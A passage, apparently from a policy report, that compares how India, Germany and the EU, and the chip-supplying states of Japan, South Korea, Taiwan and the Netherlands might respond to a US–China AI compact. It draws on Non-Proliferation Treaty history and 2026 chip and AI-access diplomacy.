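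The terms are loose. A bilateral statement accompanying the signature covers light regulation, supply chains and private investment. According to NDTV, the two governments "signalled their intent" to cooperate on access to high-end processors, which is much weaker than a promise to supply them. India's duties are equally vague. Bhandari (2026) notes in *India Signs the Pax Silica* that the declaration offers trusted partners access to the full range of American AI technology, so far with no licensing conditions. Bhandari also warned in March that Washington would have to assure its partners it would not withdraw the technology arbitrarily.

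Two more arrangements followed the same pattern. In an interim trade framework covering graphics processors and data-centre equipment, India agreed to drop import licensing that slows American technology goods (Business Standard, 2026). In November India joined a second American-led text, the San Francisco Declaration, on semiconductors, minerals, energy and manufacturing (Outlook India, *India Joins US-Led San Francisco Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026).

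India has not joined WAICO, the Chinese-led organisation, although many of its partners in the BRICS group of emerging economies have. WAICO grew from 29 to 38 members in its first month, according to *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026). *The geopolitics of AI* (The Week, 2026), an opinion article, suggests that security concerns are a likely reason India has stayed out and warns that it could lose influence over rules that others are writing.

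At the BRICS summit in New Delhi in September 2026, Xi Jinping proposed an open-source AI community with joint work on language models and specialised training (Raj, *Xi proposes open-source AI, manufacturing push*, 2026). *Xi's open-source AI pitch* (Hindustan Times, 2026) contrasts this with the path between Washington and Beijing that India had proposed at its own earlier summit. Ten days later, India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told a meeting of Global South countries in New York that AI must not create new divides (Hindustan Times, *AI must not create new divides, Jaishankar tells Global South*, 2026).

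Raja Mohan sees a hard-nosed strategy in India's combination of speeches about global governance and practical deals that bring in American technology. By the definitions of the four responses, India has made an access bargain with the United States and is hedging to a limited extent. Bhandari expects the hedging to continue. India kept Huawei out of its telephone networks for its own reasons, and Bhandari thinks it would treat Chinese AI suppliers the same way, without taking instructions from Washington.

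### The assurance over the "kill switch"

The American cut-off of June 2026 tested the bargain four months after India signed it. India lost access to the Anthropic models along with everyone else. Its delegation raised the matter at the Pax Silica summit in Washington while the ban was still in force. S. Krishnan, the senior official in India's electronics and IT ministry, said the Americans had assured him that "access to technology, once it is provided, will not be cut off" (Seth (2026), in *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*).

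The assurance is worth having but rather weak. It comes from an Indian official's description of a conversation, and Krishnan himself called it "an understanding". It covers only technology that Washington has already provided, so it will lose value quickly as new models appear every few months. Krishnan also said that the Americans were considering a review of models before release, which would let them withhold a new model without cutting off anyone's existing access.

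Under the 2008 nuclear deal, India had a written agreement, a right to stockpile fuel and a list of alternative sellers. A country can stockpile uranium and, to some extent, chips, but not a model that runs on an American company's servers. It can download only open-weight models. Krishnan appeared to understand the limits of the US assurance he had been given. *India Hopeful on Continued AI Access After US Assurance* (Patel, 2026) quotes him as saying that India should not depend too much on "any one source of supply".

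Indian ministers also deal directly with the companies. On 3 December Jaishankar met Anthropic's head of global affairs, Tino Cuéllar, and discussed trusted partnerships (Hindustan Times' *Jaishankar meets Anthropic's Tino Cuéllar in Delhi; discusses trusted tech partnerships* (2026)). Good relations with an AI company may bring early access, but they could not have protected India in June, when Anthropic obeyed the American order within hours.

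### Models, chips and engineers

India has a real AI programme, though it is small by US and Chinese standards. In 2024 the government approved about $1.2 billion for it over five years. By late 2025 the programme had gathered about 38,000 graphics processors, which researchers and start-ups can rent at subsidised prices. Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, presented a model with 105 billion parameters at the February summit, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek-V3, from late 2024. Parameter counts are a crude measure of ability, but nobody in India has a frontier model.

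More hardware is on its way from abroad. Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, describes an 8-exaflop supercomputer that the Emirati state company G42 will install in India with the American chip designer Cerebras. Emirati money pays for it, and Indian rules will govern the data. If the figure refers to the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, the machine can perform 8 × 10^18 operations a second, about as many as 8,000 H100 chips. At half of its peak speed it would reach 10^24 operations, the point at which MIRI's draft agreement makes training illegal, in

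10^24 / (4 × 10^18) = 250,000 seconds, or about three days.

So India already has, or soon will have, enough computing power to break a strict general compact, but not the means to replace that power. Bhandari points out that the government's subsidised computing relies on Nvidia and Google chips. India's first large commercial chip factory, which Tata is building in Gujarat with a Taiwanese partner, is designed for chips no finer than 28 nanometres, several generations behind those in an AI data centre. If India stayed out, MIRI's draft would restrict its imports of even these chips. Indian firms rank among the world's top ten suppliers of backup power systems and switchgear for data centres, according to Bhandari, but other countries make those too.

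India is in a weaker position on chips than it was on nuclear technology in 1968. It had a little uranium of its own then, and its engineers could build reactors from designs they had already learned. Chips wear out within several years, and they would become obsolete even sooner under a compact that stopped short of a full halt. A general compact would also leave India without the kind of alternative supplier that kept the Tarapur reactors running.

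India is far stronger in other respects. It no longer depends on foreign wheat, and Raja Mohan argues that American companies need its engineers, data and customers. He cites Google's plan for a $15 billion AI hub in Visakhapatnam and the nearly 2,000 patents that Micron, an American memory-chip maker, has credited to its Indian engineers since 2019. Under a compact, India's market would be a more durable source of leverage than its engineers or the Google hub, because a company cannot easily replace a market of 1.4 billion people. Engineers can move, and Google's chips in Visakhapatnam would remain under American export law.

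India also has nuclear weapons now, so a threat to bomb a data centre there would hardly be credible, even though MIRI's draft lets signatories destroy a forbidden one by force. Signatories could still credibly threaten India with sabotage or a cut-off of chips.

### Indian views of a "G2"

The September summit in Washington revived talk of a "G2", in which the United States and China would run the world between them. In Business Standard's *The G2 illusion* (2026), the political scientist Amitabh Mattoo calls the idea a chimera. He argues that the two powers lack the similar goals, agreed spheres of influence and willing followers they would need. At the summit they made no progress on Taiwan or export controls, and they disagreed about whether they had even discussed a memorandum on contact between their armed forces in a crisis.

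Mattoo worries most about a series of small American deals with China, each easy to justify, that together damage India's interests. He writes when Indians feel that Washington has imposed tariffs on them while embracing Pakistan. An AI agreement could easily be one of these deals. The incident channel looks harmless, and so would a joint list of dangerous capabilities or a shared rule on who may buy the largest clusters. Unlike in 1968, India might have no single moment at which to object.

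Jaishankar has been more diplomatic. In September he called for a "Goldilocks" balance between the United States and China and for flexible partnerships among middle powers (Open Magazine's *Jaishankar’s ‘Goldilocks’ Pitch* (2026)). He presumably wants the two to cooperate enough that no one has to choose sides, but not so much that they settle matters without India. On 3 December he told a technology conference in New Delhi that AI would reshape the global order and that India needed both its own capabilities and trusted partners (Hindustan Times' *AI to reshape global order, India needs stronger capabilities, trusted partnerships* (2026)). He also listed reliable supply chains, according to Open Magazine's *AI, innovation and geopolitics* (2026).

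### What India would do under each form of compact

Under a consultative compact, India would very probably carry on as it is, since it would have nothing to refuse. It would ask Washington for briefings, say in public that other countries should have a place in the talks, and go on buying American chips. If Mattoo is right about small deals, Indian officials might notice too late that the talks have turned into rules.

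If the US and China agreed to limit their own AI development, they would be doing roughly what India asked of the nuclear powers in 1965, since the strongest countries would restrain themselves first. India would probably praise the agreement. It would also try to profit by inviting American companies to build in Visakhapatnam what they could no longer build at home. If chips kept arriving, India could narrow the gap with the two powers within a few years, and they would then ask it to accept limits too. India would probably ask for something in return, such as guaranteed chips or a vote on the rules. If the two powers cut off its chips at the start, India would have to bargain much sooner and from a weaker position.

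India's response to a general compact would depend on whether the limits also bound the United States and China. If they did, as in MIRI's draft, India's old complaint of nuclear apartheid would not fully apply. It would still object to a council where only two countries vote, and above all to Chinese inspectors with a veto over what Indian companies train. Indian and Chinese soldiers killed each other on the Himalayan border as recently as 2020. India seems to have less than a one-in-four chance of signing such a text unamended in its first year. It would more likely stay out, announce that it was observing the limits voluntarily, as it did with nuclear tests after 1998, and negotiate for a seat on the council or for neutral inspectors. If it got either, it would probably join within a few years, because losing access to ordinary chips for long would badly damage an economy that exports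 software.

If instead the agreement let the two powers keep building frontier models and permanently barred everyone else, India would most likely refuse openly. Almost every Indian party would support the refusal, and the argument in Jaswant Singh's essay would apply with few changes. India would then run its existing chips for as long as they lasted, use the open-weight models it had already downloaded, and wait until one of the two powers needed India, as Washington did in 2005.

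The wait might be shorter than 34 years if Washington still wanted India as a counterweight to China, but the exception would be harder to get. In 2008 American pressure was enough to get China to accept one, whereas Beijing would be a party to the AI agreement and would have to agree from the start. India would therefore need to offer China something as well, perhaps a border settlement or greater access to its market for Chinese electronics, and either would be politically difficult at home.

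## Germany and the European Union: bargaining from inside

West Germany disliked the NPT almost as much as India did, but it signed in November 1969 and ratified in May 1975. Before and after signing, it bargained over how the treaty would work in Western Europe, and it won favorable terms. A government that expects to join a US–China compact eventually but wants better terms first can learn more from West Germany than from India. The European Union now hopes to influence the rules on AI from inside an American-led group, though it has less to bargain with than West Germany and its partners had.

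### Why Bonn objected

West Germany had promised its allies in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons. Under the NPT, it would owe that promise to the Soviet Union as well, possibly forever. Malin (1967), in *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany*, a State Department briefing paper, attributed German objections to Bonn's unspoken reluctance to give up all access to nuclear arms while Moscow still blocked German reunification. Germans also resented that Washington had sought agreement with Moscow on a draft before consulting its allies.

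Shortly before he died in 1967, Konrad Adenauer, chancellor until 1963, called the treaty "the Morgenthau Plan squared", a reference to an American wartime proposal to strip Germany of its heavy industry. Franz Josef Strauß, the finance minister and leader of the Bavarian conservatives, was just as blunt in private. *Letter, Minister Franz J. Strauß to Chancellor Kurt G. Kiesinger* (Strauß, 1967), written that February, warned that the treaty would make Germany the object of a "super-cartel of the world powers". Strauß refused to sign under "American blackmail" and passed on a claim that the United States was threatening to stop supplying enriched nuclear fuel. The claim may have been only a rumour, and by October American diplomats had instructions to say, if asked, that the fuel would keep coming.

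German industry also worried about inspections. German reactor builders would have to accept them, while French ones would be exempt because France was a nuclear-weapon state, and German firms feared that foreign inspectors would steal trade secrets. Italy shared the concern, and Roberto Gaja, a senior Italian diplomat, told the Americans that France might use its exemption to attract nuclear investment.

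Hardly anyone in Bonn liked the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969* quotes an American diplomat who could not find one supporter among the "50 or 60 top politicians and officials". Willy Brandt, the foreign minister, wanted to sign anyway because refusal would damage his policy of easing tension with the East. At the end of August 1968 Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger asked what the consequences of staying out would be. Swidbert Schnippenkötter, the government's disarmament commissioner, replied that they would be "objectively low". Wilhelm Grewe, the ambassador to NATO, thought the alliance would benefit if the treaty failed, though he expected "a severe stress test" if Germany was to blame.

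Chancellor Kiesinger put off deciding whether West Germany would sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until after the election of September 1969. Brandt signed it within weeks of becoming chancellor. The terms had hardly changed since the treaty opened for signature, so the election decided the matter. A forecast of how Germany would respond to an AI compact should likewise allow for changes of government.

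### Inspection through Euratom

Bonn and its partners did best on inspection. Euratom, the European Community's nuclear agency, already had its own inspectors. According to a State Department history, William Foster, the chief American negotiator, told the Soviets in August 1967 that Euratom also legally owned all the civilian nuclear material in its member countries. It had four facilities that host-country officials could not inspect without Euratom's consent. The IAEA would therefore find it hard to inspect anything in Western Europe unless Euratom agreed.

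Moscow dismissed Euratom's checks as "self-inspection". The Germans and Italians feared that IAEA inspectors would duplicate or replace Euratom's, and that France would leave the European system. They also objected to what diplomats called the guillotine, a rule that would impose IAEA inspection automatically if the two agencies had not reached agreement by a deadline. An American draft of April 1967 included such a rule, with a three-year limit, until the Germans got it replaced.

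In October 1967 the five Euratom members without nuclear weapons (West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg) agreed on a common position. They wanted the IAEA to verify Euratom's own safeguards system under an agreement between the two agencies. They also wanted inspectors to follow nuclear material instead of examining whole facilities, and they wanted fuel supplies to continue while the agencies negotiated.

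American officials disagreed about how far to accommodate the Germans. Adrian Fisher of the arms control agency thought that Moscow would never accept the German drafts and that delay could cause the treaty to fail. George McGhee, the ambassador in Bonn, answered that quick progress was not worth losing the confidence of "perhaps our most crucial ally".

| What Bonn or its partners wanted | What they got |
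|---|---|
| The IAEA verifies Euratom's system instead of replacing it | A joint agreement, which the two agencies signed in 1973 |
| Inspectors follow material and do not examine whole facilities | Treaty wording that concentrates on material, wherever it is |
| No deadline that weakens Euratom in the talks | An 18-month limit, which members avoided by ratifying late |
| The same inspections for nuclear-weapon states | Voluntary American and British offers covering civilian plants |
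| A limited term, perhaps 15 years | 25 years, then a conference on extension |
| A future European federation may inherit a member's nuclear status | An American interpretation, which the treaty's text leaves out |

The five got most of what they wanted on procedure by delaying their ratifications. American officials had discussed this as a way for Euratom members to protect their position. The German memorandum *Aufzeichnung des Ministerialdirektors Ruete* (1969) records that in November 1967 Washington secretly assured them it would consider the state of the talks between Euratom and the IAEA before ratifying the treaty.

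When Germany signed the NPT, it attached a long statement, which IALANA's *Vorbehalte der Bundesregierung bei Unterzeichnung des NPT 1975* (2020) reprints in full. Germany said it would not ratify the treaty until Euratom and the IAEA had reached an agreement that met its conditions. It also insisted that the treaty must not hamper civilian research or European unification, and claimed the right to decide for itself which equipment fell under the export rules.

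West Germany could delay signing because the treaty existed largely to bind it, and the Soviet Union would not ratify until West Germany had signed. Even so, West Germany changed only how the treaty worked. It agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons, but did not get equal status with the nuclear powers or a real obligation on them to disarm.

### What American pressure achieved

West Germany could have built nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive's *West German Conservatives Feared Signing NPT Would Leave the Federal Republic "Defenseless"* cites a 1966 American intelligence estimate that the country could produce enough material for a weapon within two years.

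*Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (Gerzhoy 2015) argues that American protection was not enough to keep Germany from building nuclear weapons, and that the United States also had to threaten to withdraw it. The usual explanation is that protection alone made a German bomb unnecessary. *Article Review 50* (Miller 2016) explains Gerzhoy's reasoning. An ally in danger can never be certain that its protector will stay, so it wants its own weapons as insurance. To stop it, the protector threatens to leave if the ally continues and promises to stay if it gives up. The threat works only on an ally that depends heavily on the protector's forces.

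Gerzhoy counts 12 of 27 American client states as having explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War despite American protection, which is hard to explain if reassurance alone was enough to stop them. There is also direct evidence of a threat. The National Security Archive's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question* reports that President Kennedy told the British the United States would consider "hauling out" of Europe if Bonn broke its 1954 promise.

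Miller finds the argument convincing but incomplete. Gerzhoy does not make clear how much reassurance an ally needs, and Washington's decision to drop the jointly owned NATO nuclear force seems to have revived German interest in the bomb. The theory also does not explain why allies start weapons programmes if they can foresee the pressure. Miller's answer is that the United States had no reputation for enforcing non-proliferation until the 1970s. In addition, by 1969 the German defence minister was telling the Americans that Germany would not produce its own nuclear weapons, whether or not it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

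The threats did more to keep Bonn from building a bomb than to make it accept the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). American officials mostly tried to avoid cornering the Germans over the treaty's wording. Walter Stoessel of the State Department warned in October 1967 that "attempts to force the German hand" could backfire. In 1968 the Germans asked for a presidential declaration that the United States considered the alliance necessary. Washington offered to reaffirm the North Atlantic Treaty and accepted that a fundamental change in NATO's guarantee would justify leaving the NPT.

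Washington could use the same combination to press Europe to accept an AI compact, threatening to withhold troops, chips or models and promising to supply them to governments that signed. But the promise is less believable than it was in 1968. Chatham House's *Trump's treatment of US allies has weakened his negotiating position with Xi* (2026) reports that many close partners have concluded that the American commitment may be a relic. A government that expects to lose American protection anyway has less reason to make concessions to keep it. The threat to withhold chips or models would be stronger, since Washington showed in June 2026 that it can cut off a model in an evening.

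### The AI Act

The EU's own leverage is access to its market of about 450 million people. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, applies to any company that sells AI systems or models in the EU, wherever it is based. Developers of general-purpose models must document them and comply with EU copyright law. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, and its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order a model off the market.

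The Act takes effect in stages:

- February 2025: bans on a few practices, such as social scoring.
- August 2025: the duties on new general-purpose models.
- August 2026: the Commission's power to enforce those duties.
- August 2027: the deadline for models that were on sale before August 2025.

Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, were also originally due to take effect in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

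The Act has had some effect on American companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Commission's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, though Meta refused. The EU also has a FLOP threshold and an office to receive developers' notices, both of which a compact's monitors would need. But its threshold is ten times the level at which MIRI's draft would ban training, and crossing it only adds to a developer's duties. The Act also applies only to models that companies put on the European market, so a laboratory that trains a model in Texas and never offers it in Europe has no duties to the Commission. A compact would largely concern that kind of training.

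### Gigafactories and Mistral

The EU has been slower to build computing power than to regulate AI. In February 2025 the Commission announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", which it described as sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each. On 30 July 2026 it opened a tender for up to seven of them. The EU and national governments will provide up to €10 billion, about half of it from the EU, and hope to attract at least €20 billion from private investors.

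The full €30 billion for gigafactories is about $35 billion, or 5% of what Brookings expects five American companies to spend in 2026 alone. It is also well short of the €320 billion that the Commission estimates is needed over ten years for autonomy in cloud computing, AI and semiconductors, according to headlines from Agence Europe (2026). The same day's headlines report that the Japanese group SoftBank plans to invest up to €75 billion in French data centres, two and a half times the gigafactory total.

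The gigafactories would still matter under a strict compact. If the 100,000 chips were H100s, one site could reach the 10^24 operations that MIRI would forbid in under three hours. The EU is therefore preparing to subsidise machines that a general compact might soon put under foreign inspection, and will probably have to buy most of the chips from American designers.

Mistral, the French company that comes closest to a European frontier developer, also depends increasingly on Nvidia for hardware and on Microsoft for finance and customers, according to Brookings. It increasingly sells computing capacity in Europe and hosts other companies' models, which may be a sound business but does little to reduce Europe's dependence on American suppliers. An American export order could prevent Mistral from getting its next generation of chips, even if the order didn't name the company.

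Germany's interests differ somewhat because its strength is in manufacturing. In July 2026 it agreed with France to expand cooperation on industrial AI and advanced semiconductors (German Federal Government, 2026). Brookings considers industrial AI the most realistic opening for middle powers because American platforms are less entrenched there, although China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. MIRI's draft lets signatories keep developing specialised models. A German machine-tool maker could accept such an agreement more easily than Mistral could, so Germany would probably be more willing to sign than France.

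### Joining Pax Silica

France's doubts about American leadership had already delayed the EU's entry into Pax Silica. Paulic (2026), in *Semiconductors*, reports that in March 2026 France was ready to vote against letting the Commission negotiate because it feared that the grouping would mainly serve American economic interests. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica, the US-led chip pact* reports that France described the pact as an attempt to colonise Europe, though France denied that it alone had held up the mandate.

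Finland and Sweden had already signed individually, so some European countries would have taken part even if the EU had stayed out. The Commission argued that members should join as a bloc. To win over the doubters, it promised to consult national governments before meetings and on any change in substance, and pointed out that the declaration left the EU free to regulate. Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission to have EU join US* (2026) adds that the Commission planned to ask Washington to confirm European access to advanced semiconductors "without any export restrictions".

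The member governments' ambassadors approved joining Pax Silica on 3 June without discussion, and the Commission signed later that month. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents this as a contribution to European technological sovereignty. Weeks earlier, the Commission had proposed a package to strengthen Europe's own chips, cloud services and data centres. Europe will need American and Asian chips for years while it tries to build alternatives, so the two policies conflict less than they seem to.

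However, the guarantee that Europe sought covered semiconductors, so it could not help when the American order cut off Anthropic's newest models nine days after the ambassadors' vote. The governments had spent months settling how they would deal with one another inside Pax Silica and much less time on what Washington could withhold. Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026) criticizes the lack of a European Parliament debate or a published impact assessment, either of which might have raised that question.

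Germany and the Netherlands also signed in their own names. This gives them a direct voice in the group, but it lets the United States deal with either government without going through the EU.

### European reactions to the summits

According to Decode39's *G2. Europe watches Trump-Xi pragmatism*, when Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, Brussels feared that the two would begin settling issues that affected everyone, including AI standards, supply chains and critical minerals, between themselves. European officials did not want the talks to fail, because a US–China trade war pushes more Chinese exports into Europe. They wanted calmer relations without a private deal, but this was hard to secure because they were not part of the talks.

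In *Europe after the Failure of the US-China Summit*, the Italian political scientist Nathalie Tocci (2026) argues that people with this fear give the two leaders too much credit. She points out that the leaders reached no public agreement on trade, technology or war. In her view, a G2 that governs from above and an order in which middle powers rewrite the rules exist side by side and compete. Her evidence that Europe still counts includes its support for Ukraine and its trade agreements with Latin America, India, Indonesia and Australia.

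Tocci's argument is persuasive on trade and war, where Europe has money, weapons and customers. It is weaker on AI, where Europe buys much of what it needs from the United States and China. It also dates from May, before Washington and Beijing agreed on an incident channel and spoke of guardrails, small steps in which Europe had no part.

European governments have been making their own arrangements with Beijing. Chatham House reports that Friedrich Merz agreed to 17 cooperation deals there in February, and warns that separate deals help China play allies off against one another. Such deals also weaken any European complaint that Washington is talking to Beijing without its allies.

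### Does a large market buy a say?

On an optimistic view, the United States and China would have to take European rules into account because their companies want European customers. Brookings accepts that access to the market has changed how large American companies behave. But it calls regulation without independent capability "dependence management," because Europe can make a foreign product safer or more open but cannot guarantee that it will get the product.

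The events of June support the objection. The AI Act's heaviest penalty is to remove a model from the European market, and Washington did that to Anthropic's models without asking the Commission. The threat of losing market access can influence a company that wants to sell, but it has little force against a government that has decided to stop the sale. Brookings also expects that Washington could respond to an independent middle-power effort with licence conditions on chips, tighter cloud contracts or tariffs on semiconductors.

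Europe's market would give it more leverage once a compact existed and the two powers needed help running it. If they capped AI training at home, some of their companies would look for somewhere else to do it, and Europe could offer them engineers, electricity grids and a large market in which to operate legally. Washington and Beijing would then want the EU to apply the same cap, and the EU could ask for something in return. The two powers would also need European customs officers to watch for smuggled chips. Dutch lithography machines would provide further leverage, though the Dutch government, rather than the EU, controls the export licences.

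The EU would be in a still better position if it had an inspectorate, as Euratom did in 1967. Euratom could demand that the IAEA verify its work because it already had inspectors in the plants and legal title to the uranium. The Commission's AI office receives documents from developers and can demand access to their models, but it does not own the chips or keep inspectors in data centres. The gigafactories offer a fairly cheap way to start. The Commission could require every site that receives public money to register its chips and admit European inspectors. If the United States and China reached an agreement, Europe could propose that their inspectors check the European system instead of entering each company's data centre. The EU would need to have inspectors at work before the negotiations, because a plan for an inspectorate would not persuade the other parties.

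### What the EU would do under each form of compact

The EU would almost certainly accept a consultative compact. The Commission would welcome the talks and ask Washington and Beijing for briefings, while Germany would privately press Washington for early warning of incidents. France would complain more loudly than Germany about being excluded, but the compact would impose no rules for either country to resist.

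A mutual compact would be popular in Europe, where many politicians would see it as proof that the AI Act had been right. Deciding whether to adopt the same limits would be harder. France would have good reason to let Mistral catch up and to invite American researchers to Paris, while Germany would worry about losing access to chips. The EU would probably put off a binding cap for at least a year or two while the members argued. If the two powers made chip sales conditional on matching limits, most governments would give in much sooner.

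Under a general compact that also bound the United States and China, Germany would most likely act as it did with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1969. It would sign with a long list of conditions, then delay ratification until it was satisfied with the inspections. There is perhaps a 60% chance that Berlin would sign within two years of the text opening for signature, assuming that the United States still has troops in Germany and that the text lets European inspectors carry out some of the inspections. Without both conditions, the chance should be well under half. France would be slower to sign, but without an independent supply of chips it could not stay out as comfortably as it stayed out of the NPT.

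If the United States and China kept building frontier models and barred everyone else from doing so, Germany would probably not sign the agreement in the first two years. It would campaign for guaranteed access to the models, with written terms and a penalty for cutting off access, and would sign later if it got those guarantees. France would refuse openly and try to organise other countries against the agreement. American pressure could change Germany's decision, particularly if Russia looked threatening.

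Divisions among its members could weaken Europe's position under any compact that limited it. Poland and the Baltic states depend most on American troops and would be inclined to sign whatever Washington asked them to, while France would hold out for terms that protect Mistral. A treaty that touched on national security would probably need every member's consent, so one government could block the EU's signature, as France nearly did over Pax Silica. Washington could then sign agreements with the willing members one at a time.

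Delay is useful only if the members agree on what they are waiting for. In 1967 five governments reached a common position within about two months of the Soviet proposal on inspection, and the superpowers had to work around it. Today 27 governments would need to do the same. They could probably agree quickly on how inspections should work, since none of them wants Chinese officials in its data centres. They would find it much harder to agree on whether Europe should have its own frontier models, and that disagreement would give Washington its best chance to deal with them separately.

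## Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands: states the chip supply depends on

An agreement that limits chips would need help from the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, because nobody can make the most advanced AI chips in quantity without them. All four also depend on the United States for protection, which limits how hard they can bargain with it. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan were in a similar position half a century ago, when each was developing the skills to build nuclear weapons and the United States wanted them not to build any.

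### Japan keeps the means to build

Japan signed the NPT in February 1970 but did not ratify it until June 1976. A 1969 foreign ministry planning paper had recommended doing without nuclear weapons for the time being while keeping the economic and technical ability to make them. Conservatives in the ruling party disliked giving up the option for good, and the nuclear industry wanted inspection terms as favourable as Euratom's. Takeo Miki, who had pressed the Americans on disarmament as foreign minister in 1967, was prime minister when Japan ratified.

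Ratifying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did little to limit Japan's ability to build a bomb later. In 1977 Japan opened a reprocessing plant, built with French help, to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. It now owns about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium, nearly 9 in Japan and the rest in Britain and France. The IAEA assumes that 8 kilograms is enough for one bomb, so the stock in Japan would be enough for about a thousand. Inspectors account for the plutonium, and Japan has broken no rule by keeping it.

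### How Washington stopped South Korea

South Korea's military ruler, Park Chung-hee, started a programme to build nuclear weapons because he doubted that the United States would protect his country. *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* (Hayes and Moon, 2011) traces his decision above all to President Nixon's opening to China in 1971, which Washington arranged without consulting Seoul. Park feared that the two powers would sacrifice South Korea as they adjusted to each other. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976* (Burr, 2017) cites research that puts more weight on Nixon's decision in 1970 to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in South Korea.

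The Americans learned of South Korea's nuclear weapons programme gradually. In July 1974 the US embassy in Seoul reported only a "visceral feeling" that senior defence planners wanted to be able to build nuclear weapons. A French diplomat later confirmed that France was negotiating to sell South Korea a reprocessing plant. Park had also told Korean journalists that his scientists would build bombs by 1977. In early 1975 a CIA officer, Richard Lawless, discovered the programme itself, according to the National Security Archive's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Ambitions* (2017).

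South Korea's nuclear weapons programme was called Project 890. About fifty scientists and technicians worked on the warhead, without much success, and more than 250 people worked on missiles. While this work continued, South Korea ratified the NPT in April 1975, largely because Canada had made ratification a condition of selling it a reactor.

That summer Washington decided to ask Seoul to cancel the French plant. *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott* told Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, that South Korea could lose an American loan for Kori II, its second US-built power reactor, if it refused, and could have a share in a future regional plant if it agreed. France would not object as long as its company got back the roughly $4 million it had spent.

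South Korean officials refused at first, complaining mainly about Japan. The acting foreign minister, Lho Shing-yong, said that Japan was doing the "same thing" without having signed the NPT (it had signed but not yet ratified). The American ambassador reported that the difference in treatment "clearly sticks in Korea's craw". American officials replied that Japan did not border North Korea. In October 1975 an American official pointed out that the plant could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for about three bombs, and the South Korean ambassador conceded that the point was "devastating".

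Seoul ended its talks with France in January 1976. History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions* reports that Kissinger agreed with his Canadian counterpart that the allies had struck a "knockout blow". But Park did not suspend Project 890 until December, after American officials warned that it threatened the alliance. Hayes and Moon think reassurance mattered more than the threats. The United States had revised its war plan in South Korea's favour, and in August 1976 it sent warships and bombers to the peninsula after North Korean soldiers killed two Americans at the border.

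Even then, some researchers continued work that would preserve the option of building a nuclear weapon, particularly work on missiles. In January 1977 President Carter gave them a new reason to continue when he ordered the withdrawal of an American division and the nuclear weapons based in South Korea. Lodal and Elliott had warned in 1975 that cancelling a contract would not remove South Korea's basic motive. In June 1978, however, the CIA found no evidence that anyone was still designing a weapon.

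### Taiwan promises four times

Taiwan's government began its nuclear weapons programme in 1966, two years after China's first nuclear test. Cheung's *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons* says the government wanted to be able to produce a bomb quickly without keeping a stockpile. American officials watched Taiwan closely after Nixon's visit to Beijing in 1972, partly because a Taiwanese bomb could have wrecked Washington's new relationship with China.

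*U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) describes three confrontations over Taiwan's nuclear work in three years. In September 1976, Taiwan's government promised to stop all reprocessing work after evidence emerged that it was secretly trying to buy the technology. In January 1977, inspectors at its main nuclear institute found what the Carnegie Endowment describes as a secret exit port in the reactor's fuel pond, and Taiwan agreed to redirect its research. In 1978, signs of a hidden uranium enrichment programme led to another promise.

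The United States threatened to end nuclear cooperation with Taiwan, which also faced the possible loss of American protection. In 1976 Premier Chiang Ching-kuo even offered to pay for American scientists to live in Taiwan and work anywhere in its nuclear programme. He later complained that Washington was treating Taiwan in a way that few other countries would tolerate.

The work started again in the 1980s. This time the CIA had an informant, Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of the nuclear institute. It moved him and his family to the United States in January 1988. Chiang, by then president, died the same month, and the Reagan administration confronted his successor, Lee Teng-hui, with Chang's evidence. Taiwan shut down its research reactor, and American specialists came to dismantle a plutonium separation plant. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) noted that March that Taiwan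 was still publicly denying it had planned to make nuclear weapons.

Washington succeeded with South Korea and Taiwan because they could not replace American protection, but it had to keep watching them for years. An AI agreement would raise the same problem if it followed an improvement in US–China relations, since such an improvement had alarmed both governments in the first place.

### How an advanced chip is made

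Much of the chip industry now operates under the same three governments. An AI chip starts as a design, usually American, made with American software. Japanese companies supply much of what a factory needs to make the chip, including polished silicon wafers and photoresist, a coating that hardens or softens under light. The Japanese company Tokyo Electron makes machines that spread the coating.

A lithography machine then projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer. The factory washes away the softened coating, etches the exposed pattern into the wafer, and repeats the process for each layer. Finer patterns need shorter wavelengths of light. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light at 193 nanometres, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres. EUV machines are standard for the most advanced chips, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them.

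Taiwan's TSMC runs most of the factories that use them for AI chips. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. TSMC usually packages the processor and memory together.

| Step | Main suppliers | Approximate world share |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu and Sumco (Japan) | half |
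| Photoresist for advanced chips | several Japanese companies | 90% |
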